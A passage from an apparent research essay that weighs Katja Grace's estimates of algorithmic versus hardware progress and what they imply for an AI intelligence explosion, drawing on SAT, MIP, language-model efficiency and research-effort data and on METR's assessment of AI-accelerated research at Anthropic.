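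Grace doesn't say how she combined these results. The report has no formula, weights or error bars, so the 50 to 100 percent range is best read as her judgement after looking at all the data. Hernandez and Brown likewise wrote that most of her estimates require "substantial amounts of judgment". AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress* (2017) repeats the range "with low confidence".

Selection bias is a reasonable argument for ending the range at 100 percent, even though MIP and the spin models are well above that. Grace wrote that readers should treat many of the estimates as optimistic, because people notice and report on problems where progress is fast, which is how MIP and the physics simulations came to her attention, and because developers work harder on things that are easy to measure. She doesn't say whether she lowered the range for this reason.

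The choice of areas is another reason not to treat the range as an average for all software. One reader who commented on the report when it came out thought Grace had picked areas mainly for how easy it was to get data, "so as to start under the streetlight".

### How smooth was progress?

Grace also concluded that improvements "tend to be incremental" and form a relatively smooth curve on the scale of years. Factoring, Go, and chess before its 2008 jump fit this description fairly well. SAT fits less well, since yearly gains nearly tripled from one two-year period to the next. Grace noted that some versions of MIP software brought more than five times as much progress as others.

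The largest jump in MIP performance came in 1998. *The Mathematics of László Lovász* (2023) describes an almost tenfold speedup from a single new version of CPLEX, which added cutting planes and supporting features. A cutting plane is an extra constraint that rules out fractional answers without ruling out any whole-number ones. Ralph Gomory had published algorithms based on cutting planes four decades earlier, in 1957, and Bixby describes the 1998 jump as mining a "theoretical backlog".

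Trends also look smoother when they average more problems. Hernandez and Brown noted that the steady trend in MIP comes partly from combining many problems of varying difficulty. Progress on a single problem can be abrupt. In records collected by the SAT researcher João Marques-Silva, one problem took 1,805 seconds in 1994 and 0.11 seconds in 1996. Another was still unsolved after 3,000 seconds in every year he listed up to 2001. He had chosen the problems to illustrate fast progress, and Grace couldn't tell what hardware he had used.

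In *The SAT Museum*, Biere, Fleury and colleagues (2023) ran SAT solvers from three decades on the same hardware, using six sets of competition problems. They included most of the competition winners since 2002 and two older solvers. Newer solvers consistently did better, with small improvements in most years and larger jumps every three to five years. One jump came around 2006, when solvers began to simplify problems before searching for a solution. Biere and colleagues acknowledge that they all have a stake in the competitions and that developers train new solvers on old competition problems. Both could exaggerate total progress, but neither obviously explains why it came in jumps.

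## What the finding implies for an intelligence explosion

Grace's figure describes programs that people improved. Getting from there to a forecast about AI that improves itself takes four further claims:

1. Her six areas are typical of algorithms in general.
2. Software gains are separate from hardware gains, so software could keep improving on a fixed set of computers.
3. The pace of past progress shows how much improvement a given amount of research effort brings.
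4. Progress in areas such as chess and SAT predicts progress in AI software.

If all four claims were true, AI researchers running on existing computers could improve their own software at roughly the historical pace of hardware progress, and then faster as they became more capable. Each claim faces a serious objection.

### Selection and the typical algorithm

Grace's warnings about selection and the "streetlight" comment count against the first claim. Another commenter on the report objected that chess and Go mainly show what happens when a lot of effort goes into one narrow problem. SAT is arguably more general. A third reader, of Grace's summary, pointed out that AI planning researchers once made their programs about ten times faster by translating planning problems into SAT.

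Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, took their list of problems from 57 textbooks, so their selection did not depend on which areas were known for fast progress. They found 113 families of algorithms, each a set of methods for solving the same problem. They counted a new method as progress only if it reduced how fast the worst-case number of steps grows with the size of the problem.

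The gain from this kind of progress depends heavily on the size of the problem. In the phone book example, the better method was about 50 times faster. In a book of a million pages, it would be about 25,000 times faster, taking about 20 looks instead of 500,000.

About half the families had improved little or not at all, while 14 percent had improved by more than 1,000 percent a year. The table shows the median family, with its yearly gain converted to Grace's ratio using the same hardware rates as before.

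| Items in the problem | Median improvement per year | Software-to-hardware ratio for the median family | Families that improved faster than hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 6% | 13–17% | 18% |
| 1 million | 15% | 30–40% | 30% |
| 1 billion | 28% | 53–71% | 43% |

The median algorithm family reaches Grace's range of 50 to 100 percent only on very large problems, so her range is too high for a typical algorithm.

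But Sherry and Thompson counted only exact methods and worst cases, which leaves out most of the progress Grace recorded. SAT and MIP solvers became faster mainly on problems that come up in practice, and they are still very slow in the worst case. Chess programs don't count as exact methods, because nobody can check that a move is the best one.

*The Impact of Approximation on Algorithmic Progress* (Li, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) fills part of this gap by surveying methods that accept some error. In one example, finding the shortest route through 85,900 stops took 136 years of processor time, while an approximate method can handle up to 100,000 stops in minutes and guarantees a route no more than 1.5 times as long as the shortest. Only about 20 percent of the 118 problems surveyed had benefited much from approximation. The paper also cites earlier research which found that about half of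 the problems on a similar list already have a method whose number of steps grows as slowly as possible with the size of the problem.

Li and colleagues think this should make people sceptical that deep learning can find good approximations for most problems. I'd be careful with that inference, 

because their evidence concerns guarantees that hold for every possible input, and a system can be very useful without one.

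Self-improving AI needs progress only in the algorithms it spends its time running, so it wouldn't make much difference if sorting, for example, stayed at its limit forever. Whether the six domains Grace studied resemble AI therefore matters more than whether they are typical of all algorithms.

### Hanson's puzzle

When Hanson read the draft in June 2013, he was struck that software and hardware had improved at such similar rates. Huge companies make hardware, with large internal research programmes and great economies of scale. Algorithms mostly come from small groups that watch and copy one another. He considered four explanations:

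- Both are digital, and digital technologies may simply improve quickly. But many others have not improved nearly as fast.
- Both fields use software tools, which may drive progress in each. But neither field gives these tools much of the credit.
- Better algorithms may make each new generation of hardware possible. This was not the story he had heard.
- Better hardware may make better algorithms possible. He thought this fitted at least roughly.

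Hanson saw two ways hardware could drive software progress. Faster computers let researchers test more ideas and so find more improvements. They also make it worthwhile to use methods with a high overhead. Suppose an old method takes n² steps on a problem of size n, and a new one takes 1,000 × n. The old method is ten times faster on problems of size 100, the largest a slow computer can manage, but the new one is ten times faster at size 10,000. Switching to the new method looks like software progress, though someone may have known it for decades.

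If hardware drives algorithmic progress, an AI rewriting its own code on a fixed set of machines would run out of ideas that those machines could test and run, and would then have to wait for new chips. Hanson concluded that self-improving algorithms were less likely to produce huge gains.

The SAT experiment by Fichte and colleagues counts against the overhead explanation, at least for SAT, because the new solvers beat the old ones even on a 1999 computer. But the new solvers' developers may still have needed modern hardware to discover what works.

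Hardware gains can also depend on software. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a post on language models, points out that as chips get faster and more numerous, programmers must work hard just to keep them busy. If this work succeeds, it appears in a company's records as more computing power rather than as algorithmic progress.

Language models provide the best recent evidence on how far the two can be separated. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated that between 2012 and 2023 better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of performance by a factor of about 22,000. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out what produced this reduction.

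They started with a small transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models, and removed improvements to see how much more computation it needed. Most improvements reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of two. With all of them, the small transformer was only 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the older type of network that transformers replaced.

Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with the amount of computation. They estimated the advantage at about 77-fold for 2017 computing budgets. At 2023 budgets, switching from an LSTM to even an early transformer recipe gave a 352-fold gain. A better rule for dividing computation between model size and training data also helps more at large scale. Together, these two changes made up 88 percent, measured in doublings, of the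 3,360-fold total gain they could account for. For a small training run, the total might be only 20-fold.

At its historical rate, hardware would have doubled 5.5 to 7.3 times over those eleven years. The same set of discoveries therefore gives a software-to-hardware ratio of about 60 to 80 percent for small training runs, which is within Grace's range, and 160 to 210 percent for large ones, which is well above it.

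The large-scale figures are extrapolations, since the biggest network in these experiments had 29 million parameters (adjustable numbers), and a small error in the trend would change them a lot. The figures also don't rule out big software gains on fixed hardware. Anyone who had thought of the transformer and could afford a large training run could have had the 77-fold advantage on 2017 computers. An AI with a large data centre might make a similar discovery and benefit immediately. But such a method can look unimpressive in small tests, so the AI might need large, expensive experiments to recognise it.

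### The missing data on research effort

Answering Yudkowsky's question about returns on cognitive reinvestment takes data on research effort, and Grace had hardly any.

If software doubled in efficiency every year in two fields, Grace's method would give both the same ratio, even if one field needed more work for each successive doubling. For example, one field might always have 100 researchers, so each doubling would take 100 researcher-years. The other might start with 100 researchers and double its workforce every year, so its first three doublings would take 100, 200 and 400 researcher-years.

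Suppose AI takes over the research, and each doubling in efficiency lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers. In the field with a constant workforce, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, as in Yudkowsky's Moore's law example. In the field with a growing workforce, the number of AI researchers doubles each time but so does the work required, so every doubling still takes a year. If the human workforce had needed to quadruple every year, the doublings would take one year, then two, then four. Progress speeds up only if each doubling requires less than twice as much work as the one before.

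Chips appear to be well on the accelerating side of that line. Hernandez and Brown quote a 2017 economics paper by Bloom and colleagues, which found that doubling chip density required more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Density doubled about every two years, or about 22 times over that period, so each doubling needed only around 14 percent more researchers than the last. Grace had no comparable data for any of her six areas.

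Hernandez and Brown report that private investment in AI start-ups rose from $7 billion in 2012 to $40 billion in 2018. They also report that training efficiency in image recognition doubled every 16 months. If investment is a fair measure of effort, each doubling took nearly 50 percent more effort than the one before. Investment is a very crude measure, though, because most of that money did not pay for research on image recognition.

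Software progress depends on compute, the computing power available for experiments, as well as labour. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. In this model, doubling labour without adding compute speeds up research by only 46 percent. An AI with a fixed number of chips would therefore keep accelerating only if each doubling took less than 46 percent more research effort than the last. The start-up figures are too crude, and too close to that threshold, to show whether AI software falls below it.

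### From chess and SAT to language models

Forecasters have used Grace's findings despite these gaps. Hernandez and Brown drew the modest conclusion that algorithms and hardware can contribute on a similar scale, and that a model of AI progress should include both. They estimated that the largest AI training runs used 300,000 times as much computation in 2018 as in 2012. After accounting for better algorithms, they estimated that effective computation grew by a factor of 7.5 million, which implies a factor of 25 from software. That is about 18 doublings from computation and fewer than 5 from software, although much of the extra computation came from higher spending rather than better chips.

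Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, made a similar estimate in her 2020 work on when AI might transform the world. She needed to know how quickly the computation required to train a transformative system would fall. She started from Hernandez and Brown's halving time and a colleague's summary of Grace's report, then assumed slower progress than either suggested, partly because such a system might need separate advances in areas such as vision, language and motor control. She left a lot of room for judgement and expected some readers to prefer a faster rate.

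The faster rate would have been the better guess for language models. Ho and colleagues estimate that the required computation has halved every eight months, which is 225 to 300 percent of hardware's historical rate. Gundlach and colleagues cite a critic who argues that correcting for bias might reduce the total gain about tenfold. Progress would still be 150 to 200 percent of hardware's rate.

One likely reason is that SAT, factoring and linear programming are mature fields where specialists refine methods for well-defined problems. AI research has more room for a new design to produce large gains at once. Researchers disagree, though, about how much the transformer contributed. Ho and colleagues credited it with about 20 percent of the gains over nine years, while Gundlach and colleagues credited it with 72 percent of the gains they reconstructed.

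It is also unclear how much of this progress is algorithmic. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that changing some assumptions could shift some estimates by nearly a factor of ten, and that most software progress might come from better data. Patel and Han tested the data explanation in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) by comparing model designs and datasets from 2019 with much more recent ones. The older dataset consisted of web pages that Reddit users linked to and upvoted. The newer ones draw on the whole internet and use trained classifiers to select text that improves performance. They found that data accounted for most of the gain, though they call it naive to conclude that work on models mattered much less.

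An AI could write better filters for itself, but it might have to wait for new data about the world. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers, among other obstacles, whether AI would need millions of examples of people doing every job, which could take decades to collect. It concludes that data shortages would slow an intelligence explosion but not stop it.

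### Direct evidence from Anthropic

Now that AI companies use AI for their own research, people can look for the feedback loop directly. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff at Anthropic, which develops Claude. It published the results in November 2026 as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

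METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on an index of AI capabilities had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

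Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. METR tentatively guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. Tadepalli puts AI's share below 50 percent. He argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy more compute for their experiments, and that this extra compute accounts for part of the acceleration.

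*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a series of short posts that a pseudonymous writer began in 2024, offers a different explanation. OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when the company introduced models trained to reason at length, and AI agents were then too weak to have caused the speed-up. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, so they may have had the same one-off speed-up a year later. METR agrees that factors other than AI probably influenced the late-2025 acceleration, but thinks AI is now the main cause.

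Even if METR is right, a single doubling in speed doesn't show that another will follow. Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. If each further gain is much harder to find, research could instead settle at a faster but steady pace. METR saw no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. Outsiders can't check this because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.
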